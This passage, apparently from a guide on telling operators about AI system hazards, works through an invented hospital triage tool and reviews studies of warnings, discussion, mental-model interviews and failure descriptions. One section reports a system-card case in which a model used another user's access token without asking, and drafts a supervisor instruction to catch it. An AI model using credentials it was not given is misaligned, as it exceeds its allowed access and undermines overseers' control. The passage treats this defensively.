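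Of the studies here, this one is the most encouraging for conversation, but the drivers already knew how cars crash and weren't questioning an expert about an unknown hazard. Discussion probably helped by getting them to commit to a change in front of colleagues, which is useful when people know what to do but don't do it. The nurses in the invented hospital have a different problem, since they would gladly check the right letters if someone could tell them which ones to check.

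Kines and colleagues (2010) coached the foremen of two Danish construction gangs to bring safety into their daily conversations with workers, and used three other gangs as controls. Before the coaching, workers recalled safety coming up in 6 to 16% of their conversations with the foreman. Afterwards, safety talk increased several times over, and the share of correct observations in site inspections rose by 7% in one gang and 12% in the other, with no significant trend among the controls. Two gangs are too few to generalise from with much confidence.

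Zohar and Polachek (2014) ran a randomised trial in a manufacturing company. Seven to nine of each supervisor's workers described their latest conversation with the supervisor, and supervisors in the experimental group received two individual feedback sessions based on those descriptions. Safety climate, self-reported safe behaviour and independent safety audits improved in that group. Information did flow from workers back to supervisors, and it changed what supervisors said next. However, the workers were reporting on how their supervisors talked to them, not on a hazard the company had yet to identify.

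Only one of the trials that Robson and colleagues reviewed resembles the hospital's situation. Staff at 47 Swedish health care workplaces recorded violent incidents on a checklist for a year, and at some of these workplaces they also held regular, structured discussions of the incidents. The workplaces that held discussions did slightly worse on the outcome measure than those that only recorded incidents. Robson and colleagues considered the trial weak because many participants dropped out, and the dropout rate differed between the groups.

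The result is also ambiguous. The original study, by Arnetz and Arnetz (2000), found about 50% more recorded violent incidents at the workplaces that held discussions. Either violence had increased or staff had become better at noticing and recording it. A hospital that starts discussing its triage tool with staff should likewise expect reported errors to rise at first, even if the tool has not changed.

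### Clinicians: leaflets and visits

Researchers in health care have tested both modes on professionals, but separately. The Cochrane review *Printed educational materials* (Giguère and colleagues, 2020) found that sending clinicians printed information, rather than nothing, raised the share of cases in which they followed the recommended practice by a median of 4 percentage points. Another Cochrane review, *Educational outreach visits* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2007), found a median improvement of 5.6 points when a trained person visited clinicians where they work.

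The gap is under two points, and it comes from different trials with different clinicians and targets. Visits also often come with other help, such as reminders or feedback on past prescribing. Both modes probably have small effects, though a visit may have a slightly larger one. Printed material seems more useful than its reputation suggests, since it costs almost nothing per reader.

Combining warnings with exchange may work better than using either alone. In the 2009 version of Cochrane's review of educational meetings, Forsetlund and colleagues reported median improvements of 13.6 points for meetings that mixed lectures with interaction, 6.9 for lectures alone and 3.0 for interaction alone. These figures also come from comparing different trials, so the order could be partly luck. *Virtual learning environment and its relationship with worker characteristics* describes a survey of Canadian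 workers in which awareness of hazards was likewise higher among those whose training had combined active and passive methods. A plausible reason is that people discuss a hazard more usefully once someone has told them the basic facts.

All these recommendations were settled before anyone delivered them. The visitor knew which drug the doctor should prescribe, and the doctor's questions did not change the guideline. The trials show that dialogue can help a little to pass on existing knowledge, but they do not test whether it can produce new knowledge.

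### The argument for exchange when nobody understands the hazard

The case for exchange with a poorly understood hazard therefore rests less on trials than on an argument with four premises:

1. The issuer does not know the cause, the frequency or the trigger.
2. Operators meet failures that the issuer does not see.
3. Operators recognise those failures and report them.
4. The reports change the warning or the system.

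Two-way exchange can produce information that no notice could have contained, but only if all four conditions hold.

Whether the issuer of a warning knows about a hazard depends on who counts as the issuer. A hospital may not know about a hazard that the system's developer has known about since testing. In that case, discussion among operators is a poor substitute for a page in the manual, as it would have been with MCAS. Before asking 40 nurses to search for a trigger, the hospital should ask the developer whether it has already found one.

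In some jobs, operators see things that the issuer cannot. The triage nurse has the letter in front of her, while the developer may never receive it for privacy reasons. Even with complete logs, the developer would learn only that she changed "routine" to "urgent", not that a postscript was her reason. A supervisor of AI agents, however, often sees only the finished action, so a developer with the logs may well see more than the supervisor does. The claims handler, who is short of time, is somewhere in between.

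Reporting is most likely to fail because staff don't notice the error. Someone who has accepted a wrong suggestion cannot report it, and the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment resisted only about a fifth of the wrong suggestions. Staff also fail to report errors they do notice. The inspector general of the US health department estimated in 2012 that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured only 14% of the events in which Medicare patients came to harm, often because staff did not consider the event reportable. A wrong urgency class that the nurse has already corrected is even easier to leave unreported than a harmful event.

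Group conversation doesn't guarantee participation either. Pandit, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Fostering Safety Communication among Construction Workers*, cite earlier research in which one crew member or the foreman filled in the paperwork at safety planning sessions while the rest were largely unengaged. Their survey of 57 US construction crews found more exchange of safety information in crews with a better safety climate and closer bonds. The survey covered only one point in time, so the exchange may have produced the better climate. Still, the teams where exchange works may be those where people already speak up.

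For reports to change something, somebody has to read them and be able to act. Sorting them can be slow, as Anthropic found with its users' complaints in the spring of 2026, and a hospital usually cannot alter the model at all. It can revise its instructions to nurses the same afternoon, though, or have certain letters read twice, and these changes may be enough to make reporting worthwhile. (How to run the reporting channel is a subject of its own.)

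### What forty nurses can find between them

When nurses pool what they see, they are more likely to learn of a rare failure. Suppose the triage tool fails on one letter in 2,000, at random. A nurse who handles 200 letters in four days has about a 10% chance of encountering the failure (1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^200). Forty nurses handle 8,000 letters in the same four days, and the chance that at least one of them encounters it is about 98%.

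Nurses may not recognise or report every failure they meet. If they recognise and report only a fifth of them, each letter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a useful report, and the chance of at least one report in four days falls to about 55%. Because one report seldom reveals a pattern, the table also gives the chance of three reports, which is roughly the fewest from which somebody might guess a trigger.

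| Share of failures recognised and reported | Chance of at least one report in four days | Chance of at least three | Failures, on average, up to the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 76% | 1 |
| 60% | 91% | 43% | 1.7 |
| 20% | 55% | 5% | 5 |
| 3% | 11% | under 0.1% | 33 |

The bottom row is roughly the product of the one-fifth figure for radiologists and the 14% from hospital reporting systems. Those figures come from very different settings, so the product is only an illustration. In it, 40 nurses do about as well as a single fully alert nurse would, so most of the benefit of pooling is lost.

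Waiting longer can make up for some of the underreporting. If staff report a fifth of failures, 20 working days give the same chances as four days of perfect reporting, so a hospital that can wait a month will probably receive three reports. It needs to collect them in one place, because if the 40 nurses report to five different managers, the chance that any one manager receives two reports of this failure within four days is about 6%, compared with 19% if they all report to one person.

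The collector also has to pick out reports of this rare failure from many others. At 60 wrong proposals a day, the nurses see about 240 in four days, and about four of those come from this failure. If they report a fifth of all wrong proposals, the collector gets about 48 reports, of which on average fewer than one concerns this failure. The calculation also assumes that each nurse's chance of noticing the error is independent of her colleagues'. If the error looks plausible, it will look plausible to all of them, so a larger team won't help much.

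The last column of the table matters most for severe hazards. When nurses report one failure in five, an average of five letters go wrong for every report that arrives, and about 15 go wrong by the time there are three reports. That may be acceptable for the sake of finding the trigger if each failure makes a patient with a routine infection wait two extra days. It is not acceptable if patients with suspected cancer wait two months, and the hospital should then restrict the tool before looking for the trigger, for example by running the tool on old letters.

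### How discussion can mislead, and what it costs

Groups tend to make poor use of what only one member knows. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) reviewed 25 years of experiments in which each member of a group held some facts that the others lacked, and the group had to combine them to reach the right decision. Groups spent far more of their discussion on facts that everyone shared, and they were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. The nurses are in roughly this position, because only one or two of them will have seen the clue to a rare failure. It helps if, before the meeting starts, each nurse writes down what she noticed.

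A meeting can also leave staff confident in something false. Suppose a respected senior nurse says that the tool gets worse in the afternoon. Errors happen at all hours, so others can recall some after lunch, and the idea ends up in the instructions. Nurses are then less careful with the tool in the mornings. Pandit and colleagues mention groupthink, in which members censor differing views, as a drawback of close-knit teams. Groups can also mistake chance for a pattern. If a group considers 20 independent possible patterns in its reports, and each has a 5% chance of looking real by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

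A notice can also spread a false belief, and faster than a discussion can, but its issuer can check it before sending it. The hospital can check what comes out of a discussion too. Its specialists could compare error rates for morning and afternoon letters before anyone tells the nurses to be careful after lunch. Until then, the hospital can honestly say only that two nurses suspect a difference and that it is checking.

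A one-hour meeting for 40 nurses takes 40 working hours, in which they could have handled about 250 letters, assuming an eight-hour day. A notice that takes two minutes to read uses 80 minutes, or about eight letters. Two-way exchange could also happen in ten minutes of an existing team meeting, or through a named person whom nurses can ring with a question. Either would take much less time than the one-hour meeting and might achieve most of what it would.

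None of the trials and reviews above compared one-way with two-way communication among people who operate AI systems. Robson and colleagues searched the literature only up to 2007, and Dyreborg and colleagues only up to 2015. The closest experiments let operators experience an automated system's failures during training, so they too tested practice. The advice to the hospital is therefore an inference from studies of drivers, builders and doctors, plus the four-premise argument and some arithmetic.

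### A rule for choosing

Employers should consider urgency first. If the next failure could do harm before a conversation can happen, the employer should send a notice at once, even if it can cover only what has gone wrong, what is still unknown and what to do for now. Some problems will be over before the next monthly meeting. An urgent notice should still name somebody who will answer questions, so that two-way exchange can start as soon as the notice is out.

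After that, the choice depends on what the employer knows and how bad the harm could be.

| What the employer knows | Harm is mild or easy to reverse | Harm is severe or permanent |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger and what to do about it | Send a notice and check that staff understood it | Build a control if possible, send a notice, and have staff practise the response |
| That failures occur, but not the trigger | Say so in a short notice, then collect and discuss what operators see | Restrict the tool or add a second check first, then look for the trigger with operators' help |
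| Only that something seems odd | Ask operators what they have noticed before issuing instructions | Pause the affected use and tell operators why, then investigate with them |

In the top row, exchange adds little beyond a clear notice and some practice, so an employer short of time can skip the meeting. Exchange becomes more useful in the lower rows, provided that operators can see the evidence themselves and somebody will act on what they report. If supervisors of agents see only finished actions, the employer has to either give them access to the evidence first or rely on logs and tests.

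For the triage tool with its 3% of unexplained errors, the hospital would start with a notice on the first day, giving the error rate and saying that nobody knows what triggers the errors. If some of the errors involve suspected cancer referrals, those letters would get a second reading from the same day. The nurses would note the corrections they make, and after about a month the collector would bring the suspected patterns to a short meeting, where the specialists would test them on letters they have re-read. If postscripts turn out to be the cause, the hospital moves to the top row of the table, and a one-way notice telling the nurses to read the postscript is the best way to inform them.

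## Finding out what operators believe and need to know

Before the hospital writes to its 40 nurses, it has to learn what they already believe about the triage tool. People who know a system well are poor judges of this. *Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 2013) explains that experts forget what it was like to be a novice and write about whatever they find interesting. For example, engineers call a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year a "100-year flood", without realising that the phrase makes the flood sound more likely and more predictable to other people.

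Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues set out the mental models approach in *Risk Communication* (2002). A mental model is what a person believes about how something works and how it goes wrong. According to Morgan and colleagues, a message should concentrate on what people need to know and do not know yet, a rule that risk messages often break.

### The method step by step

1. Draw the experts' model: a diagram with arrows showing what affects what, ending in the harm.
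2. Interview operators individually, starting with open questions.
3. Compare the two, noting what operators lack, what they have wrong and what they know that the experts left out.
4. Survey a larger group to see how common each belief is.
5. Draft a message about the gaps that matter.
6. Test the draft on operators for understanding and on experts for accuracy, then revise it.

For the triage tool, the experts in step 1 are the developer's engineers and the specialists who re-read letters for the hospital. Documents can replace experts who are unavailable. For example, *A qualitative study of the knowledge, attitudes, and behaviors of people exposed to diesel exhaust at work* took its expert model from published literature.

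The interviews are the hardest part, because a question can easily reveal the answer. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom describe interviews about smart electricity meters that opened with "What have you heard about smart meters?" People liked the meters, but they wrongly expected them to report how much electricity each appliance used. A more specific first question could have revealed the meters' real purpose, and the researchers would have missed the mistake. The interviewer therefore begins broadly, asks for more on whatever the person mentions, and raises specific topics only when the person has nothing more to say. The interviewer corrects mistakes only at the end. Subject experts find this difficult, so a good interviewer who knows little about AI may do better than the developer's engineer.

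Group interviews are quicker but, like meetings, tend to miss beliefs that only one person holds. After the interviews, two people independently compare each transcript with the experts' model and add a category for anything the model lacks.

For the survey, Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom prefer true-or-false statements because multiple-choice questions give more clues to the right answer. People who see a false statement repeatedly may remember it as true, so the survey should end by giving the correct answers.

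### How many interviews are enough

Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom say that 10 to 15 interviews are often enough to capture the most common beliefs. Researchers usually stop when further interviews bring up nothing new. If one person in five holds a belief and would mention it, the chance of hearing it at least once in 14 interviews is about 96% (1 − 0.8^14). For a belief held by one in 20, the chance is about 51%.

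Missing rare beliefs does little harm if the goal is to correct common mistakes, so Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, propose that researchers aim for the most salient ideas rather than all of them. But when nobody knows what triggers a hazard, a rare belief may be the useful clue. If two of the 40 nurses have noticed the trouble with postscripts, interviewing 14 nurses at random gives only a 58% chance of reaching at least one of the two.

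To save time, the hospital could interview 14 nurses from different shifts and levels of experience, and ask the rest in the survey whether they have noticed anything odd. Interviewing everybody would take 20 working hours, at half an hour for each of the 40 interviews.

### What the method found in chemical workplaces

Cox, Niewöhner and colleagues (2003), in *The Use of Mental Models in Chemical Risk Protection*, adapted the method for two workplace chemicals: perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, and the rosin-based flux used in soldering. They diagrammed the chemical experts' beliefs and built "user models" from open interviews with workers who handled the chemicals. By comparing the two, they found gaps and misunderstandings, but also sound beliefs and habits that safety information could reinforce. A message that only corrects workers could lead them to doubt these sound beliefs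 and habits too.

Workers may know more than they can say. *Workers' understanding of chemical risks*, a study of electroplaters, found that they knew the immediate effects of their chemicals well, mostly from experience, but struggled to explain how exposure happened. The study warns against mistaking this for ignorance. A nurse may likewise be unable to say why she distrusts a proposal, but an interviewer may see the reason by bringing old letters and asking her to work through them aloud.

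Workers are less reliable at estimating quantities. In *Workers' Mental Models of Chemical Exposure in the Workplace*, Pettersson‐Strömbäck, Liljelind and colleagues (2010) had 32 workers in Swedish plastics firms predict their own exposure before seeing each new measurement. According to the summary in *Risk perception, barriers, and working safely with silica dust in construction*, the workers judged by the tasks they had been doing and generally guessed too low. The hospital should therefore ask nurses about when the tool goes wrong, but take the error rate from its re-read sample.

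The clearest example of experts missing something is a case study on mothballs, reproduced in *The Art & State of Safety Journal Club* (2021) from DCHAS, the chemical safety division of the American Chemical Society. Researchers had modelled how the vapour spreads through a home without considering how people use the product. When Riley and colleagues interviewed 22 users, about a third reported other uses, such as freshening the air, and most of those using mothballs against moths didn't keep them in sealed containers. More than half thought the smell drives moths away. The vapour actually kills moths, and anyone who can smell it is breathing it in. Someone who thinks the smell repels moths might add more mothballs until the room smells.

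AI developers can make the same mistake as the vapour researchers if they test a system only on its intended use. Interviewers might learn that nurses also paste discharge summaries into the triage tool, which has never been tested on such documents.

### Whether the resulting messages work better

The evidence is encouraging but thin. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review that searched the literature in 2014, found over 100 papers applying the method but only 12 that tested a finished message. Eight of those had a control group, and five assigned people at random. All 12 reported some benefit, usually in knowledge. However, the researchers often wrote both the message and the knowledge test, which favors their message.

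One of the randomised trials measured health outcomes. Teenage girls in the United States either watched an interactive video about sexually transmitted disease or received printed material. The girls who received printed material learned about as much but were twice as likely to be diagnosed with a disease. One of the printed items was a book with the same content as the video, so the difference may come from the format rather than the interviews used to develop the content.

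At work, the results are weaker. Niewöhner, Cox and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Mental Models Approach*, tested the chemical information in British firms with fewer than 25 employees. They concluded that the method helped them write relevant information but doubted whether information campaigns are viable in such firms. Only 7 to 12% of their postal questionnaires came back. In *Particulate matter in the workplace*, workers knew more about harmful dust after a safety meeting based on a mental models leaflet, but it was uncertain whether they took the threat more seriously or felt better able to deal with it.

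A small employer probably shouldn't carry out the full procedure. Holding five interviews and having two operators read a draft aloud would catch many of the common misunderstandings.

### When the experts' model has holes

The method assumes that any difference between the experts' model and the operators' is the operators' mistake. This is reasonable for perchloroethylene. When a hazard is poorly understood, the experts' model may be the one that needs correcting, and the method has to change in three ways.

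The diagram must label each arrow "known", "suspected" or "unknown", so that readers don't mistake a guess by the developer's engineers for a measurement. "Known" should mean that somebody can produce the evidence. "Suspected" should mean that there is a reason to believe it but nobody has tested it, and "unknown" should mean that the harm occurs and nobody can say why.

An operator's belief that contradicts the model, or has no place in it, should count as possible evidence until somebody has checked it. Checking can be easier for AI than for chemicals, because a hospital with a test copy of the tool can run the same letter twice. To check the postscripts, it could take 60 old letters with the alarming symptom in a postscript, run them as they are, and run them again with the symptom moved to the first paragraph. If such letters make up one in 500, three weeks of post contain about 60, and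 a search for "PS" would find most of the typed ones. If moving the sentence corrects most of the proposals, the nurses were right, even if the test doesn't explain why the tool fails.

Finally, the hospital can no longer decide which beliefs to address just by how common they are in the survey. Normally it would drop a belief held by two people in 40, which makes sense if the belief is a misconception but not if it could be a clue to a real hazard. Rare beliefs need their own list, sorted by how bad the harm would be if they were true. Some odd theories contradict good evidence, and the hospital can say so instead of testing them.

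### What people ask before they start using AI

Researchers have also asked users what they want to know. In a 2019 study called *"Hello AI"*, Carrie Cai and colleagues at Google interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they tried a system that helped diagnose prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for a particular result, the pathologists wanted to know the system's known strengths and weaknesses, what information it had access to, whether it leaned towards the more or the less severe diagnosis in borderline cases, and what its designers had optimised it for. One would want to know much the same about a new colleague before relying on their second opinion.

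In 2023 Sunnie Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds, and found that the users cared more about information that would help them work with the app than about technical details. Identifying a bird is a low-stakes task, but the preference is similar.

More recent advice to employers doesn't always reflect these findings. The Institute for Work & Health's *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026) recommends telling workers what a system is doing, how it makes its predictions and how it could complement their jobs. It also suggests recruiting workers to help identify unsafe behaviour while the system is in training, which would use their knowledge much earlier than an interview after launch. The Canadian institute based this preliminary framework on existing literature rather than on asking operators what they lacked. It notes that specific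 AI systems still need their own recommendations.

The pathologists' list is a good starting point for the triage tool, though supervisors of AI agents may have other priorities, such as knowing which actions an agent can take without permission and which of those are reversible. When asked what they want to know, people don't mention things they wrongly believe they understand, so the interviews in step 2 are also necessary.

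### The triage tool worked through

Suppose the invented hospital and the developer draw this small model:

- The doctor leaves out something that is in the patient's record → the tool cannot take it into account. (Known: it reads only the letter.)
- The scan is unreadable → the urgency box stays blank. (Known.)
- Something in the letter → the tool proposes the wrong class. (3% of proposals; trigger unknown.)
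- The box is filled and many letters are waiting → the nurse accepts the proposal without reading the letter. (Suspected.)
- Nobody corrects a wrong class → a patient waits too long, or takes an early appointment that someone else needed. (Known.)

The interviews bring up four beliefs worth following up, and a survey counts how many nurses hold each.

| What nurses believe | Compared with the model | Nurses, of 40 | Decision |
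|---|---|---|---|
| "It only sees the letter, not the patient's record." | Right | 36 | Leave it out of the notice to current staff; tell new starters |
| "It runs on a computer in our basement." | Wrong and harmless: it runs in the developer's data centre | 15 | Say nothing |
| "If it isn't sure, it leaves the box blank." | Wrong and dangerous: blank means only that the scan was unreadable | 22 | Correct this first |
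| "It goes wrong when the important bit is in a PS." | Missing from the model and unknown to the developer | 2 | Test it; meanwhile ask nurses to read to the end of the letter, and say that the reason is unconfirmed |

The third belief is a sensible but false rule that nurses worked out from seeing blank boxes. If all 22 accept every filled box without checking, they pass about 1,100 letters a day, around 33 of them with the wrong class. None of the nurses would have asked about the rule. The developer's documentation could be entirely correct about blank boxes and still fail to prevent this mistake, because it would not occur to the writer that anyone takes a filled box as a sign of confidence.

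Correcting the basement theory would take up a line and change nobody's work. The hospital gives a provisional instruction about the postscripts before the test is finished because reading a few more lines takes little time and missing a symptom could do serious harm. If acting on the nurses' suspicion had added an hour's work to each shift, the hospital might reasonably have waited for the result.

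### Where this step goes wrong

Hospitals may interview only managers, who are easier to schedule. A manager knows that the instructions tell nurses to read every letter and may assume that they do. A nurse who has stopped opening letters may fear her manager more than the tool's errors, and so leave this assumption uncorrected. In the second case study that DCHAS reproduces, people who used mercury in religious and folk practices similarly saw getting caught as the main risk, and some avoided discussing its use openly. The interviewer should be someone with no say over the nurse's job, and the manager should see only combined results.

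Leading questions produce the same false reassurance. "Do you check the letter before you accept the proposal?" has an obvious right answer. "Talk me through the last letter you handled" is more likely to reveal whether she opened it.

Even after good interviews, the writer may explain how the model works instead of when it fails, which is what operators need to know. A page on neural networks is easier to write than a list of failures, especially if the developer has already supplied the page and nobody has compiled the list. Some explanation of how the tool works is useful. For example, a nurse who knows that the tool never sees the patient's record can look up what the letter omits. For any other sentence about how the tool works, the writer can ask a nurse which letter she would handle differently after reading it, and cut the sentence if she can't think of one.

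## Writing the hazard information

Once the hospital knows what its nurses believe, it can start writing the hazard information. The closest existing document is the chemical safety data sheet, which is often inaccurate and hard to understand. Kolp and colleagues (1995) checked 150 American data sheets and found accurate information on first aid in 76% of them, on protective equipment in 47%, on exposure limits in 47% and on health effects in 37%. Only 11% were accurate on all four. In an earlier study by Kolp's group, literate workers understood about 60% of the health and safety information on such sheets. A 2008 review by Nicol and colleagues linked poor comprehension to complex language and bad layout, and found that workers often did not know about the sheets or did not use them.

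These studies predate the international format that the United States adopted in 2012. That format fixed the order of the headings and the wording of standard warnings, so today's sheets may be better. But the standard symbols have not solved the problem. In *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards*, 68 hospital cleaners in Tehran understood only two of 11 hazard signs well enough to meet the American standard for safety symbols. Just 25% understood the sign for skin irritants, which a cleaner probably needs more than most people. *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* describes a South African study in which more than half of 115 farm workers exposed to pesticides did not know that the label had warning pictograms.

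Data sheets are hard for workers to use partly because they also have to serve firefighters, doctors, hauliers and safety officers. A worker has to search 16 sections for the two or three lines that concern her. An operator sheet is a short document on one system's failures, written only for the people who run that system.

### Data sheets for hazards nobody had measured

Engineered nanomaterials are made of particles less than about a thousandth of the width of a hair. The people who write data sheets for them have faced much the same problem as AI developers do today. A supplier of nanoscale titanium dioxide knew the toxicology of the ordinary white pigment, but not whether much finer particles would affect the lungs differently. *National Survey of Workplaces Handling and Manufacturing Nanomaterials* (Kim and Yu, 2016) describes a 2007 Nordic review of 30 data sheets for nanomaterials,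 which concluded that there was too little published research to base them on.

Research then accumulated, but the sheets did not reflect it. Kim and Yu collected 125 sheets from 31 Korean workplaces. Of the 85 sheets covering six materials with published evidence of harm, 64 gave no information on health hazards. Yet 108 of the 125 sheets had an entry under every heading. Because "not available" counts as an entry, a sheet could be complete and still tell the reader nothing about health hazards.

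Many of the sheets were indistinguishable from the sheet for the bulk material, and only four of the 125 mentioned that the product was a nanomaterial. Giving hazard information for the bulk material can be worse than giving none. Korea's exposure limit for titanium dioxide is 10 milligrams per cubic metre of air, but NIOSH recommends 0.3 for the ultrafine form. None of the 13 titanium dioxide sheets gave the lower figure. An employer who relied on the general limit would have allowed 33 times as much dust as NIOSH recommends.

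*NanoSafe III*, a safety guide for small laboratories, cites an evaluation of 67 safety data sheets that rated 36% unreliable on the nanomaterial and another 36% only partly reliable. The EU has required suppliers to include information on nanoforms in these sheets since January 2023, but *Managing Nanomaterials in the Workplace by Using the Control Banding Approach* still describes the missing information as a major issue.

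The AI equivalent of the bulk value is an error rate from an earlier version of the system, or from the general model the product is built on. A writer can use such a figure if they state its origin on the sheet, for example "3 in 100, measured on the version before this one". Otherwise, readers will take it for a measurement of the current system. AI developers also have less excuse for borrowing figures than the nanomaterial suppliers did, because they can run a few hundred old letters through a new version in hours, while a study of lung disease takes years.

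### What developers already publish

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that gives a model's intended uses, its limits and its performance for different groups of people. When developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic release a model, they now publish a much longer system card that includes the results of their safety tests. The main readers are researchers, regulators and companies that build on the model.

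A nurse could not work from either document. They describe the model rather than the hospital's tool, which adds its own instructions, scanner and screen. Their failure rates often come from tests designed to provoke failures, so those rates don't predict how many failures she will see in 50 letters. The documents also seldom include steps for her to take. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that, because of time pressure and AI-generated text, a system card may no longer prove that anybody at the developer understands the system well enough.

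The "Model Facts" label comes closer. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao et al., 2020) describes the label, which a team at Duke University designed after a conversation about a model that predicted which patients would die in hospital. The team had built the model to prompt early discussions about the goals of care, and somebody asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care. The danger was not obvious until the team recalled an older model that had rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients did well because doctors sent them straight to intensive care, so a hospital that used the model to ration intensive care could have denied them the treatment that kept them alive.

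The label fits on one page and includes the model's name and version, how it calculates the risk, how it performed locally, directions for use and warnings. The example label is for a sepsis model, and one of the warnings is not to use the model in intensive care without further evaluation. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* describes the sheet for the mortality model. The team revised this sheet several times with feedback from staff, and it explicitly rules out use in intensive care.

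Sendak and colleagues also explain why the usual measure of accuracy doesn't help clinicians. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. It doesn't account for how common the condition is. Suppose a model catches 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. At a hospital where 10 patients in 1,000 are sick, it raises 9 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so 8% of its alerts are right. At a hospital where 200 in 1,000 are sick, 69% are right. The AUC is the same at both hospitals, but their nurses should treat an alert very differently.

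The label is a proposal, and its designers said it needed rigorous testing. They wrote it for clinicians, who can understand some statistics. In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study, clinicians complained about developers' jargon, but participants suggested false positives and P values as a common language. A claims handler would need something plainer. The clinicians also wanted the information available whenever they used the tool, preferably inside the software.

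Short documents seem easier to use. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), compliance experts gave a short card on an AI system's risks and benefits 69 points for usability and a full report 58. Developers gave them 67 and 59. Some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions. That is a fair complaint from a compliance expert, but it matters less for someone deciding about one letter.

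### Turning a system card into an instruction

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a case in which a user asked the model to submit a change to some shared code without giving it a login. The model found an access token that belonged to another user and used it instead of asking. Suppose an insurer runs an agent built on this model to update claims records. Its supervisors need to know about this, but "overly agentic behaviour in coding tasks" would mean nothing to them. The insurer could write:

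> If the agent has no login for something, it may use someone else's. The developer has seen this in coding work, but we have not tested for it here. Before you approve a change, check the account name in the log. If it is not "claims-agent", stop the agent and ring IT security.

The writer has replaced the code with the supervisors' own work, named a sign they can see, and admitted that the evidence comes from elsewhere. The insurer must then check that the log shows the account name, because the instruction is useless if it doesn't. In any case, the insurer should first remove other people's logins from anywhere the agent can reach.

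### Do descriptions of failures help?

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this idea with 225 online workers on three tasks. A third worked alone, a third saw an AI's suggestions, and a third saw the suggestions plus a description of the AI's weak spots, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Each person judged 30 items. The researchers made up the AI's suggestions, which were right for 19 of 20 ordinary items but only two of five items in one weak spot and one of five in another.

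| Task | Where the AI was weak | Result with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | More accurate than people without AI, but no better on the weak groups |
| Labelling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No overall difference; people were about 90% right unaided |
| Identifying birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | More accurate than people without AI, and the woodpecker errors shrank |

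The woodpecker results are the best evidence for writing failures down. People who saw only the AI's suggestions did worse on the woodpeckers than people with no AI, and the descriptions removed this harm. But across all 30 items, the group with descriptions did not significantly outperform the group with suggestions alone in any task. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

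The reviews show that a true description can fail to help people. There were only two possible answers, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, someone who always chooses the opposite will be right 80% of the time. Hardly anyone seems to have done this. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI's suggestion even when they knew it was probably wrong. An instruction such as "for these reviews, choose the other answer" might have worked better than the percentage. With the woodpeckers, people could look at the picture again and see the right answer for themselves.

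Two experiments from 2025 test similar ideas, though neither is an exact replication. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000. People without AI were right 78.0% of the time. Those who saw an AI's suggestions scored 79.0%, and those who also knew that the AI was right 80% of the time scored 79.6%; neither gain was significant. People who saw the AI's accuracy for similar individuals beside each suggestion scored 81.5%, significantly more than people without AI. Knowing the overall error rate therefore made little difference, and one would expect the same for the nurses and their 3%.

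Behzad and colleagues had chosen the items so that the more specific figure was misleadingly high for half of the AI's errors. On those items, people who saw this figure followed the wrong advice more often than people who saw no figure. A hospital that names some known failures may likewise make nurses less careful with everything else, so the sheet has to make clear that the list is incomplete.

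The other experiment tested whether people can recognise the failures they have read about. In the study by Cabrera and colleagues, the screen pointed out each weak item, but a nurse with a sheet on the wall has to notice the postscript herself. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people the strengths and weaknesses of an older language model, GPT-3.5. Before and after the teaching, participants judged whether to use the model for each of 20 exam questions. Eighteen participants improved, but the study had no control group, used the same questions both times, and drew its participants from doctoral students in the field and their friends.

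The teaching also made people's judgments worse on some topics. For questions about moral scenarios, correct judgments about whether to use the model fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions that did not fit. An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, whose materials Stringham's group reused, found no improvement in the final answers people gave with the language model's help. People who know that the AI is probably wrong may still be unable to answer the question themselves. Nurses are better placed than most of these participants because they can usually read the letter and decide.

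### Which failures to include

Stringham and colleagues offer two measures for deciding whether a pattern of failure is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the system's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs divided by the number of right ones among the cases that fit the pattern. They treat a ratio of 0.5, or one wrong output in three, as high enough, but suggest a lower threshold where errors are dangerous.

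Suppose the hospital has tested letters that mention a symptom in the postscript. The tool misclassified 54 of 60 letters as they arrived, but only two once the hospital moved the symptom to the first paragraph. The error ratio is excellent, at 54 to 6, or 9. The coverage is small, because four such letters arrive a day and the tool gets about 3.6 of them wrong, which is 6% of its 60 daily errors.

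Suppose that half of all letters run to more than one page, and that these account for 36 of the 60 errors. The coverage is 60%, but the error ratio is 36 to 964, or less than 0.04. A nurse who checked every long letter would read 25 a day to find about one error. The postscript belongs on the sheet because checking for one takes a second, and when there is one, the nurse will nearly always find an error. The sheet must also state that the cause of most errors is unknown, or a nurse who has checked for a postscript may think she has finished.

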